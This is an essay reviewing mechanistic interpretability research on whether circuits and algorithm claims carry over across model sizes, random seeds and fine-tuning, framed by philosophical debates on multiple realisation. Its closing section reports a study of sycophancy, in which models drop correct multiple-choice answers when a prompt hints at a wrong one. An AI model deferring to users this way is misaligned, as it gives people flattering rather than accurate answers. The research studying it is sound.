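The two claims that leave 48 heads open are equally vague, so vagueness can't explain why one has a probability of 80% and the other 33.3%. The probabilities differ because depth is a projectible category in this example and head number is not.

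Suppose a coarse claim holds in nine out of ten new networks and a detailed claim holds in three of the ten. The coarse claim may describe the mechanism better, or it may have been harder to get wrong because it predicts less. The counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers should compare claims that make equally specific predictions.

The inequality also applies to fewer claims than one might expect, because a list of heads does not entail a claim about what those heads compute, as the sentences in which both names occur twice showed. Someone could know that the indirect-object task depends on 26 particular heads and still not know whether those heads suppress the repeated name or do something else.

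A function claim can therefore be less probable than a location claim, even though people call it "higher-level". For a lightly fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small, a researcher could, without contradiction, assign 95% probability to the location claim (the list of heads) and 60% to the function claim (the algorithm). A complete list of the network's weights would entail everything it computes, but that list is almost certainly false of any other network, so the entailment sets almost no lower bound on the function claim's probability there.

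### Kim's jade argument

If logic does not favour function claims, the case for them depends on whether their categories are projectible, meaning that what is found in some members of a category can be expected in others. Jaegwon Kim argued that multiple realisation is a reason to think they are not. He did not dispute that pain has different realisations, but thought Putnam and Fodor had drawn the wrong conclusion from this.

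Kim uses the example of jade, which people once thought was a single mineral but is actually two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose observers record millions of jade samples, all green, and then discover that every one was jadeite. The records strongly support "jadeite is green" but give no support to "nephrite is green". So "jade is green" does not gain support from its positive instances in the way a law should.

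Kim supports this with a general argument. Suppose that many observations confirm "all Fs are G". Every F is also "F or H", for any H. If "F or H" were projectible, the same observations would confirm "everything that is F or H is G", which entails "all Hs are G". A researcher could then confirm a claim about Hs without examining any. In Block's example, 50,000 arthritis patients helped by ibuprofen would count as evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus.

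Any category can be split in this way, but Kim argues that the split is harmless when the parts are sufficiently alike. Every emerald is either African or non-African, for example, and on Kim's view the two groups resemble each other in the ways that matter for induction, while jadeite and nephrite do not.

Kim then supposes that one physical state realises pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Many of his opponents define pain as being in some state that has certain typical causes and effects. On that definition, he argues, to be in pain is just to be in one of these three states, so pain is as mixed a category as jade. Suppose psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This regularity depends on how human brains are wired, so it gives no reason to expect the same of Martians, who are wired differently.

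In a further argument, Kim assumes that sciences group things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. If those states have different powers, instances of pain do not belong to one scientific kind. Psychology would then break up into separate theories of human pain, reptilian pain and so on. If individual humans differed enough, even a theory of human pain would be too broad.

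The clocks and pizzas that perform modular addition could be a neural network example of this. If "networks that add on a circle" is a category like jade, seeing a regularity only in clocks gives researchers little reason to expect it in pizzas. Finding the same abstract algorithm in both would not help, because by Kim's argument the regularity might depend on how they differ.

### Replies by Fodor and Block

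According to Block, Fodor replied in 1997 by distinguishing closed from open lists of realisations. The list for jade is closed, because only jadeite and nephrite could ever count as jade. The list for pain is open, because a creature made of silicon could be in pain even if no such creature exists. Block thinks this distinction helps Kim, since an open list seems even less projectible than a closed one.

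Fodor also argued that the success of the special sciences shows that very different mechanisms do produce the same stable regularities, though he admitted that he did not know why. Loewer reads him as holding that the special sciences have laws beyond those of physics, and finds this implausible. Loewer describes an alternative in which the special sciences pick out patterns that physical laws already produce. Neural networks clearly fit this second view, because the weights and the input determine every activation, which leaves nothing for a separate high-level law to determine. This does not explain why networks with different weights should show the same pattern.

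Block offers two reasons why different realisations might be alike. The first, which he calls the Disney Principle after the films in which teacups talk, is that the laws of nature restrict what could have the structure needed for thinking. A real teacup lacks that structure. The second is that natural selection, learning and deliberate design all produce similarities. For example, eyes have evolved more than once, and they share features because each has to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it.

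Selection favours whatever does the job, and the laws of nature allow only certain ways of doing it. Block concludes that some properties of a mental state should project across its different realisations. He calls these D properties, for design and Disney. His best example comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that when an animal learns a response to one stimulus, the probability that it will respond in the same way to another falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. Shepard found this pattern in data as different as pigeons' perception of colour and people's perception of Morse code. He also showed that, given simple assumptions about a creature's needs, a good engineer would build this pattern into it.

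Other properties depend on how a particular body happens to realise the state. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised aircraft felt pain from old dental work when their sinuses expanded. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured this, so we have little reason to expect it in a creature whose pain has a different physical basis.

For Block, then, being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which property one wants to project. Perception is a good kind for predicting how a creature will generalise from one stimulus to another, but a poor one for predicting what it will feel after losing a hand. Even jade gives a little support to inferences from jadeite to nephrite, because there are limits on what can look like jade. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised*, similarly argues that the independence of higher-level sciences from physics comes in degrees.

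Block's reply is persuasive against the claim that varied realisation always prevents projection, but it is hard to apply to a particular case. He acknowledges that people can invent a story about why selection would favour almost any trait, and that nobody knows how tightly the laws of nature restrict the realisations of thought. Block, Kim and Fodor all accept multiple realisation, but *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence for it is much weaker than Fodor assumed. Multiple realisation is easier to study in neural networks, because researchers can retrain the same architecture from new random weights and see how much the results vary.

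### Training as a form of selection

Training plays a role similar to selection. Apart from general penalties, such as one on large weights, a language model's loss depends only on its outputs on the training text. Two networks that reach a very low loss must therefore give similar outputs on that text, but training does not directly push them to compute those outputs in the same way.

The architecture plays the role that laws of nature play in Block's argument. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any transformer that answers "Mary" at the end of the sentence must have heads that bring information about the names to the final position. This coarse claim should hold for every transformer that can do the task.

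The task doesn't require GPT-2 small to rely more on the position of "John" than on the name itself. In Wang and colleagues' original sentences, both signals identify the name to suppress, so a network that used either one could answer correctly. Another network might weigh them differently and be just as accurate. The formula with 2.31 and 0.99 may therefore be closer to a peculiarity of GPT-2 small than to a general law like Shepard's.

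Training thus gives us reason to generalise only about what it rewarded. We have the most reason to expect correct answers on sentences like those in the training text. We have reason to expect a particular intermediate step only to the extent that the architecture leaves few other ways to reach those answers. We have the least reason to expect any particular behaviour on very different inputs, because two networks can agree on everything in training and still differ elsewhere, just as "green" and "grue" both apply to every emerald examined so far.

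Networks can also be similar because of shared ancestry. Block notes that two creatures may share even an accidental feature of pain if both inherited it from a common ancestor. A fine-tuned network may likewise keep accidental details of the original, including which attention head does what. The advantage of coarse claims should therefore be largest between separately trained networks and smallest between a network and its fine-tuned copy.

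### Searching for invariants across levels

If projectibility comes in degrees and depends on what one wants to predict, researchers can't choose the right level of detail in advance. Drawing on the history of neuroscience, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They observe that researchers tend to assume a mechanism is organised at whatever level their method gave good results. They propose treating the unit of explanation, whether a neuron, an attention head or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test against neighbouring levels.

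One of Hu and colleagues' examples comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Neuroscientists could still decode the details of a task from a population of neurons there after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to those details. They would have missed this if they had studied only single neurons. But Hu and colleagues also cite artificial networks in which changing single interpretable units did affect behaviour, so the coarser description is not always better.

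In Hu and colleagues' procedure, a researcher checks whether the network uses the information that a part represents, works out what the part does with it, and finds out how the parts depend on one another. The researcher then changes the conditions, for instance by retraining the network from a new random seed, and looks for what stays the same. If the components change but their organisation persists, the researcher should move to a more abstract description. Hu and colleagues allow that the search may instead support the original level of description, or show that several levels each capture part of the mechanism.

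The paper reports no new experiments, and its two main examples of invariance differ in strength. One concerns sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features can change from one training run to another, while the subspace they span, the set of directions they cover together, remains reproducible. But two runs that produced the same features would also cover the same subspace, so the subspace must be at least as stable as the features, just as a coarse claim must hold at least as widely as any finer claim that implies it.

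In the other example, algorithms stay relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carry them out change. Logic does not guarantee this result, because a list of components does not entail an algorithm. This makes it better evidence than the first example that high-level claims about function can be extended to new cases, if the descriptions of the algorithms are specific enough that they could have turned out wrong.

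## Do mechanisms stay the same across model sizes, random seeds and longer training?

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a network keeps using the same algorithm while the components that carry it out change. They used Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes trained on the same text. Pythia's developers saved each model at 154 points during training, which covered about 300 billion tokens.

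The team looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). They also measured the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters, but finding circuits in the two largest would have taken too much computing power.

The study used four tasks that even small models can learn. One was indirect-object identification. In another, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The other two test whether the model picks a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are") and a pronoun that fits a name ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should be followed by "he").

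To find a circuit, the researchers estimated how much corrupting each edge would change performance. They then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that met their 80% threshold for faithfulness. The estimates are approximate, so some of the changes they saw in circuits may come from the method.

### Heads that change roles

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar amount of training. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster, and on the indirect-object task the two largest learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

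The relevant heads also appeared at similar times. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved at the indirect-object task. All the models were trained on the same text, so the similar timing may be due as much to that text as to how transformers learn.

Head 4.6 in Pythia-160m, the temporary name mover described earlier, held that role from about 4 billion to 30 billion training tokens. Other roles moved between heads too. The war-dates task relies on successor heads, which raise the score of the item that follows one such as "11" or "Thursday" in a sequence. The main successor head, 5.9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as head 11.0 gained more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout.

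### How Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm

For the indirect-object task alone, the team also checked whether the algorithm had changed. At each saved point they classified the heads afresh by what they did, so a new head could take over a role without counting as a change. They then used path patching to compute a ratio for each step of the algorithm:

ratio = (effect of ablating the heads with the expected role) / (effect of ablating all heads that could affect this step).

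| Step | Heads with the expected role | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Write the right name | Name movers and copy suppression heads | Above 70% |
| Steer the name movers | S-inhibition heads | Mostly above 50% |
| Detect the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Mostly above 50% |

Copy suppression heads lower the scores of names that the model already predicts strongly. In GPT-2 small this lowers the score of the right answer, but in Pythia it helps by lowering the score of the wrong name.

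If an unfamiliar kind of head took over a step, that step's ratio would fall. The ratios stayed stable after the circuit first formed, even when individual heads gained or lost roles. They were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The test could have failed, so these results are good evidence for a claim about function stated in terms of head roles.

It still leaves room for some change. A ratio just above 50% means that unclassified heads produce almost half of the effect, and those heads could compute different things in different models. The test for detecting the repeated name is also lenient, because it accepts any relevant head with an above-average score for either induction or duplicate-token behaviour.

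That leniency matters because Tigges and colleagues state that the Pythia-160m circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the circuits of the other models do. (However, their description of Pythia-160m's final circuit does mention duplicate-token heads.) A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first, and an induction head attends to the word after the first "John". Either can signal that the name has occurred before. So "the network detects the repeated name" holds for every model they tested, but "duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name" fails for Pythia-160m. The ratio can't reveal this difference because it counts both kinds of head together.

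### Overlap and size

The team also compared circuits' components by dividing the number of nodes that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 nodes with 15 in common would score 15/25, or 0.6. Circuits in larger models generally changed less during training, while those in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models fluctuated more. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Circuits grew more similar to their final versions over time, so a detailed claim about where a mechanism is in a well-trained model should remain partly accurate for the same model a little later in training.

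Detailed claims held up less well across model sizes than high-level descriptions. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and node count of 0.60 for pronouns, 0.72 for both indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.90 for war dates. Each correlation rests on a handful of model sizes, so the lower ones are weak evidence. Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth to larger models spreading the same role over more heads. If so, a claim such as "26 heads do this" would fail in a larger model even if every role were still present.

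These results come from a single model family, and those about the algorithm itself come from a single task. The study also did not compare models of the same size trained from different random starting weights.

### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

Trott did compare such models. Researchers call each training run a seed, after the number that fixes its random choices. The table below uses name movers to illustrate each of Trott's five kinds of correspondence.

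| Respect | Example of a claim that could carry over |
|---|---|
| Function | Both networks have heads that copy the right name |
| Position | These heads sit about three quarters of the way through the layers |
| Development | They appear after about 4 billion tokens |
| Relation | They take their cue from S-inhibition heads in earlier layers |
| Configuration | Their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

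In Trott's view, a match in function is the only strict requirement for saying that two circuits do the same thing, but matches in the other respects make the claim more convincing. Induction heads match across models in several of these respects. They appear at similar relative depths and similar points in training, and always with heads that attend to the previous token.

Trott's own experiment examined those previous-token heads. It covered nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), or 36 models in total, at 16 points in training. Each model read sentences from ten English stories. For each head *h* and each sentence of *n* tokens, Trott calculated

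R = (1/(*n* − 1)) · Σ over *i* from 2 to *n* of A(*i*, *i* − 1),

where A(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention that the head gives from token *i* to the one before it. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1.

Strong previous-token attention emerged at about the same point in all four sizes, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. In larger models, this score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

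The heads' position was less regular. In the smallest models, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but little consistency beyond that. Depth therefore carried over only loosely for these heads, although it could have carried over well, unlike a head's number.

Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the output. The experiment therefore shows that a simple attention pattern appears at a similar point in training across seeds, but not that the heads have the same function in each network. The models also shared an architecture and training data, which makes this about the easiest test of generalisation available. Trott chose it for that reason, arguing that a mechanism that failed here would be unlikely to generalise elsewhere.

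Trott argues that even if software could soon find the circuits in each new model automatically, researchers would still need a theory of the respects in which two models are alike, and that a large collection of circuits would be hard to understand without one.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Tigges and colleagues could check for the same algorithm in each Pythia model because they already knew what it was. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test called congruity that does not require knowing the algorithm. It is based on the idea that if two networks run the same algorithm, a variant of one should be hard to tell apart from a variant of the other.

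1. The researcher finds the parts of each network that don't matter for the task, such as heads outside the circuit.
2. The researcher alters those parts to make variants. Since the altered parts don't matter, each variant should run the same algorithm as the original.
3. The researcher takes two variants of network A and one of network B, runs them on the same inputs and records their activations. Linear regression measures how well one variant's activations can predict another's, in both directions.
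4. If the first A variant is at least as close to the other A variant as to the B variant, the comparison scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The researcher then does the same with two variants of B and one of A, and adds the two scores.
5. After *n* rounds with a total score of *s*, congruity is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If variants of A and B are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so the average total per round is 1 and congruity is 1. If variants of the same network are always closer to each other, the average total is 2 and congruity is 0. If they are closer in 75% of comparisons, congruity is 0.5.

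Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on a task for which they knew the algorithms. The network receives ten numbers and must decide whether they are 1 to 10 in some order. They wrote six algorithms. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether the differences between neighbours are all equal. The other two look for duplicates by counting.

They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants that had to keep its causal structure. The variants had between 2 and 6 layers and between 2 and 8 heads per layer, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The test therefore distinguished the algorithms across architectures, and its score reflected how closely two algorithms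 were related.

Next they applied it to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with, by their count, 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the Pythia models share one circuit and that GPT-2 small and medium share another.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The variants in the calibration were separately trained networks with different architectures, but Sun and Toneva made the ten variants of each language model by patching heads outside the circuit. We therefore can't use the calibration directly to interpret a score of 0.73 here. Models in the same family also share training data and many design choices, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

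Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was only 0.48, so using the same network does not guarantee a high score, which makes similarity within a model family a less complete explanation. A more direct test would compare two families that run the same algorithm, or two members of one family that run different ones.

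### Can two networks be equivalent if one lacks a type of head?

Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8b are equivalent on the indirect-object task, and that interpreting the smaller one is therefore enough. But if Tigges and colleagues are right about the duplicate-token heads, a researcher who studied only Pythia-160m would have an incomplete list of the larger model's head roles.

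Both findings can be true, because they may concern different levels of detail. The models all detect a repeated name but use different sets of heads to do it. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of detail at which their test compares two networks depends on how the researcher makes the variants. They also argue that "the same algorithm" has no useful meaning until someone chooses a level of description.

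Patching unused heads does not reveal the level of description at which the two networks are being compared. A researcher who gets a high score learns that some description fits both networks, but not whether that description includes the types of head. They therefore can't tell from the score alone which claims about the small model to extend to the large one.

Sun and Toneva's mathematics shows why coarse descriptions are hard to compare in this way. They define the distance between two algorithms as the distance between the sets of networks that could implement them. In simplified form, they prove that

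distance between algorithms ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + difference in activations + error terms.

Here κ₁ is the greatest distance between any two implementations of the first algorithm, and κ₂ is the corresponding distance for the second. A detailed description allows few implementations, so κ is small and similar activations imply similar algorithms. Coarse descriptions are the most likely to generalise, but they allow many implementations, so κ is large and the two algorithms could be far apart even if the activations matched perfectly.

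### Modular addition as a counterexample

In much smaller networks, the algorithm itself can vary from one training run to the next. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in settings or starting weights led networks to learn different algorithms for modular addition from the same training examples. Some networks ran more than one algorithm at once.

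Clock networks add the angles of the two inputs, while pizza networks use the midpoint between the inputs' points on the circle. The midpoints for any given answer *c* all lie on one line through the centre, at the angle π*c*/*p*, and these lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza. A pizza network can therefore find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on.

The pizza method works less well for some pairs of inputs than for others, a problem that adding the angles doesn't have. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(π(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, so it depends on how far apart the inputs are. With *p* = 12, as on a clock face, the inputs 3 and 5 give a midpoint at a distance of 0.87, which is easy to place on a line. The inputs 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and gives no information about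 the answer. A pizza network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers arranged differently on each, but its signal still depends on the gap between the inputs.

McCracken and colleagues later reclassified clocks and pizzas as versions of one abstract algorithm. The coarse claim that the networks combine several partial constraints on the answer can therefore still cover both. But the strength of the signal for particular inputs differs between clocks and pizzas, so Kim's worry about jade applies to claims about signal strength, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

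The variety of algorithms that networks learn for a task seems to depend more on how many the architecture allows than on how complex the task is. Tigges and colleagues suggest that complex tasks may allow a greater variety than the simple ones they tested, but modular addition is also simple and has several solutions. The architecture allows few ways to move the names to the end of the sentence, but several ways to combine two numbers that have reached the same position. We should therefore be more confident that a new network will have name movers than that it will add numbers the way a clock does.

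### From small models to production models

The largest model in which Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits has 2.8 billion parameters, and Trott's largest has 410 million. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 240 times as many parameters and 49 times as much training text as the largest model in the Tigges study, and newer models have since overtaken DeepSeek-V3. The tasks also had to be easy enough for small models, so these studies provide no evidence about abilities that only large models have.

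The most ambitious recent claim about a production model describes it much more coarsely than a circuit would. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a small store of information that many otherwise separate brain processes can use. People can report what is in it and reason with it, while most other processing stays inaccessible.

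To look for something similar in Claude, the team developed a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it computes

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would alter h_final,t′. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts to find what an activation tends to make the model output in general, rather than in one particular context. Combining this average with the model's usual conversion to token scores gives a ranked list of words for any activation.

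Gurnee and colleagues selected these representations only because the model could put them into words. They then tested whether the same representations also served other functions of a workspace, such as multi-step reasoning. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

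This is what one would hope to see from a projectible category, since membership depended on one property and other properties turned out to come with it. The claim also isn't tied to particular heads or layers, although the effect is strongest in the middle layers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, stress that the representations share their units with other information, whereas the theory predicts specialised neurons in the brain.

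The comparison with the brain is an attempt to extend a high-level description to a very different system, as Putnam did with pain, and it succeeds only in part. Gurnee and colleagues note that activity in the brain's workspace loops back and forth, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache add that information enters the human workspace in an all-or-nothing way, which experiments have not fully established in Claude.

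Researchers have begun to replicate the findings. Anthropic describes Neel Nanda's contribution to the commentary as an independent replication of some of them on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Nanda leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Small reproductions of the word lists are weaker evidence than repeats of the swapping experiments, because researchers can compute a Jacobian lens for any transformer, whether or not it has a workspace. Nanda's replication matters more because it extends part of the claim to a model that Anthropic did not train.

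Gurnee and colleagues also compared a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the workspace already existed before this stage. Afterwards, the workspace's contents included the assistant's own reactions, such as concern about safety while the model was still reading a user's message.

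## Do mechanisms survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning starts from the original network's weights, but how much of a mechanism survives may depend on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Developers can adjust every weight, or save computing power with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

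### Tracking objects in boxes

The classic study is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024). Its models are given a description of which object is in each of seven boxes, and must then complete a sentence about what one box contains. A shortened prompt might be "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ...", which the model should continue with "apple". The description names each object before its box, while the final sentence names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding the same words earlier in the prompt and copying what came next.

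The researchers compared Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, with three fine-tuned versions of it. They used path patching to find 90 attention heads in Llama-7B, then dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. In all four models, they kept these 72 heads and the MLPs intact and replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with 72 heads | Faithfulness |
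|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Guessing among the seven objects would score 0.14, and random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. In the two arithmetic-tuned models, the circuit's 72 heads scored higher than the full original Llama-7B. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the old circuit or from the MLPs that the team left active.

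The circuit finds a box's object by its position in the list. Five heads gather information from the text around the box's first mention, and 20 heads use it to detect that position. Another seven carry the position to the end of the prompt, where 40 "value fetcher" heads use it to find the object and copy it.

To check this, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between prompts with different objects and letters. Suppose one prompt asks about the first box in its list and another asks about the third. If a group of heads carries position, copying its activations from the second prompt into the first should make the model name the first prompt's third object. If the heads carry the box's letter or the object, the model should give a different answer. The groups had the same functions in all four models, although the researchers did not determine what the first five heads contribute.

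### Cross-model activation patching

Prakash and colleagues also used cross-model activation patching to find out which step the arithmetic training had improved. This method copies activations from one model to another on the same input, whereas ordinary activation patching copies them from one input to another within a single model. They ran Goat-7B and Llama-7B on the same prompt, replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the output of the matching heads in Goat-7B, and let Llama-7B finish its computation. They then repeated the procedure with FLoat-7B in place of Goat-7B.

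Patching only the value fetchers' output from Goat-7B into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that carry the position also helped, though less. But the value fetchers may not be the only part that improved, because their output also reflects any improvements in earlier parts of Goat-7B.

Copying activations head by head between two separately trained networks would make little sense, because their head numbers don't correspond. Even matching heads could represent the same information along different directions. Llama-7B can use activations copied from Goat-7B, which is good evidence that fine-tuning largely preserved how the model represents information.

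### The heads persisted too

When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits from scratch in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each model. Goat-7B's circuit included 54 of the original 72 heads. The largest losses were among the value fetchers, where 27 of 40 remained. The team concludes that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit.

The jump from 72 to 175 heads probably overstates the change. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep, and the team began pruning from 90 heads in Llama-7B but from 200 in the fine-tuned models. Goat-7B's circuit also scored 0.77 when they ran it in Llama-7B, while the original 72 heads scored 0.66, so some of the extra heads must already have been useful for the task before fine-tuning.

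In this study, the high-level description "the model tracks the position of the object" held in all four models. The fairly detailed list of 72 heads also held up well, with faithfulness of at least 0.88. The study therefore can't show that high-level descriptions survive better, because that would require a more detailed claim to fail. The result fits the expectation that shared ancestry preserves even accidental details.

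In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in more controlled settings, including small transformers compiled from known programs. They found that fine-tuning usually makes small, localised changes that barely alter what the model can do.

### Edges change more than nodes

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that such studies used tasks the original model could already do, or fine-tuned it on general data. They chose arithmetic tasks that Pythia-1.4B did badly, such as adding and subtracting numbers up to 300, continuing a sequence, and finding the least common multiple of two numbers. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised its accuracy on the addition and subtraction task from 18% to about 80%.

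At each of a series of checkpoints, the team kept the 5% of edges with the highest estimated effect on the output. They then calculated a change rate for nodes and another for edges:

Δ = (1/*n*) · Σ over *t* from 0 to *n* − 1 of (number changed between checkpoints *t* and *t* + 1) / (number in the initial circuit).

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes when the researchers adjusted all the weights, when they used two other methods that train few weights, and when they repeated the addition and subtraction task on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Most of the new nodes were in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

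Here the coarser claim, about nodes, lasts better than the finer one, about edges, but the measure is biased towards that result. A circuit with 10 nodes and 30 edges can replace 10 of its edges and keep every node, but losing a node also means losing its edges. Both claims are also about where the mechanism is. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test whether the network still used the same algorithm, so we can't tell from their study whether a claim about function would have lasted longer than either.

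Some edges may change only because their scores are close to the 5% cut-off, but at least some of the changes are informative. When the team used them to choose five layers to receive larger LoRA matrices, accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the layers at random.

Fine-tuning can change a circuit even when the model already performs well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on tasks including arithmetic, judging sentiment and matching pronouns to gender. They measured how much a circuit changed by adding up the absolute change in every edge's causal effect. Circuits changed substantially even on the gender task, where the model began with over 85% accuracy, and in a test where it began at 100%. The effects of attention components changed much more than those of MLPs.

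Chen and colleagues trained the models on the same task whose circuit they tracked, whereas the box study's Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic and improved at the box task as a side effect. Training on a task may change its circuit more than training on something else does. The two studies also measured different things, and a circuit's original heads can still do the task reasonably well even if the relative importance of its edges has shifted.

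This matters in practice because some developers locate the components behind a skill and then fine-tune only those. If unrestricted fine-tuning would move the circuit to other components, this method trains the wrong ones. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) instead tries to predict the circuit that will exist after fine-tuning. On four tasks in Mistral-7B, the predicted circuits matched those of the fully fine-tuned model better than circuits located before training did.

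### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked whether the type of training affects how much of a circuit survives. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, and looked before and after training for the circuit behind its answers to chemistry questions. Their method learns a number between 0 and 1 for every attention head, and selects heads whose activations, when swapped in from another question, change the answer as expected.

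The original model's circuit had 297 heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had about 265 heads and kept 52% of the original heads. After RL, it had about 296 and kept 68%. This difference in retained heads was 15.8 percentage points when the models scored highest on the science questions. RL also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

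The original circuit contains 51.6% of all the heads in the model, so even a random set of heads could overlap with it substantially. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The supervised model's overlap is about 6 points above chance, and the RL model's is about 17 points above. Either supervised fine-tuning changed which heads are in the circuit almost as much as a random reshuffle would, or the method picks out rather different heads each time. Repeating the search several times on the original model would help distinguish these explanations.

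The RL model was also trained starting from the supervised one, so the comparison does not fully separate the two types of training. If the overlaps are reliable, RL brought back heads that supervised fine-tuning had removed from the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues tested only one model, and they did not check whether its algorithm had changed.

They found that the RL model's outputs moved further from the original model's than the supervised model's did, even though the RL model's circuit changed less. If that holds elsewhere, developers can't judge how well a mechanistic claim has survived fine-tuning from how similarly the original and fine-tuned models behave.

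### An old mechanism with a stronger effect

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows one mechanism through several stages of post-training. Language models often abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that training a model to be a helpful assistant teaches it to agree with people.

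The team tested four kinds of hint, including a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they replaced the outputs of eight heads with the outputs those heads produce without a hint. This restored 69% to 92% of the answers the hints had changed, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

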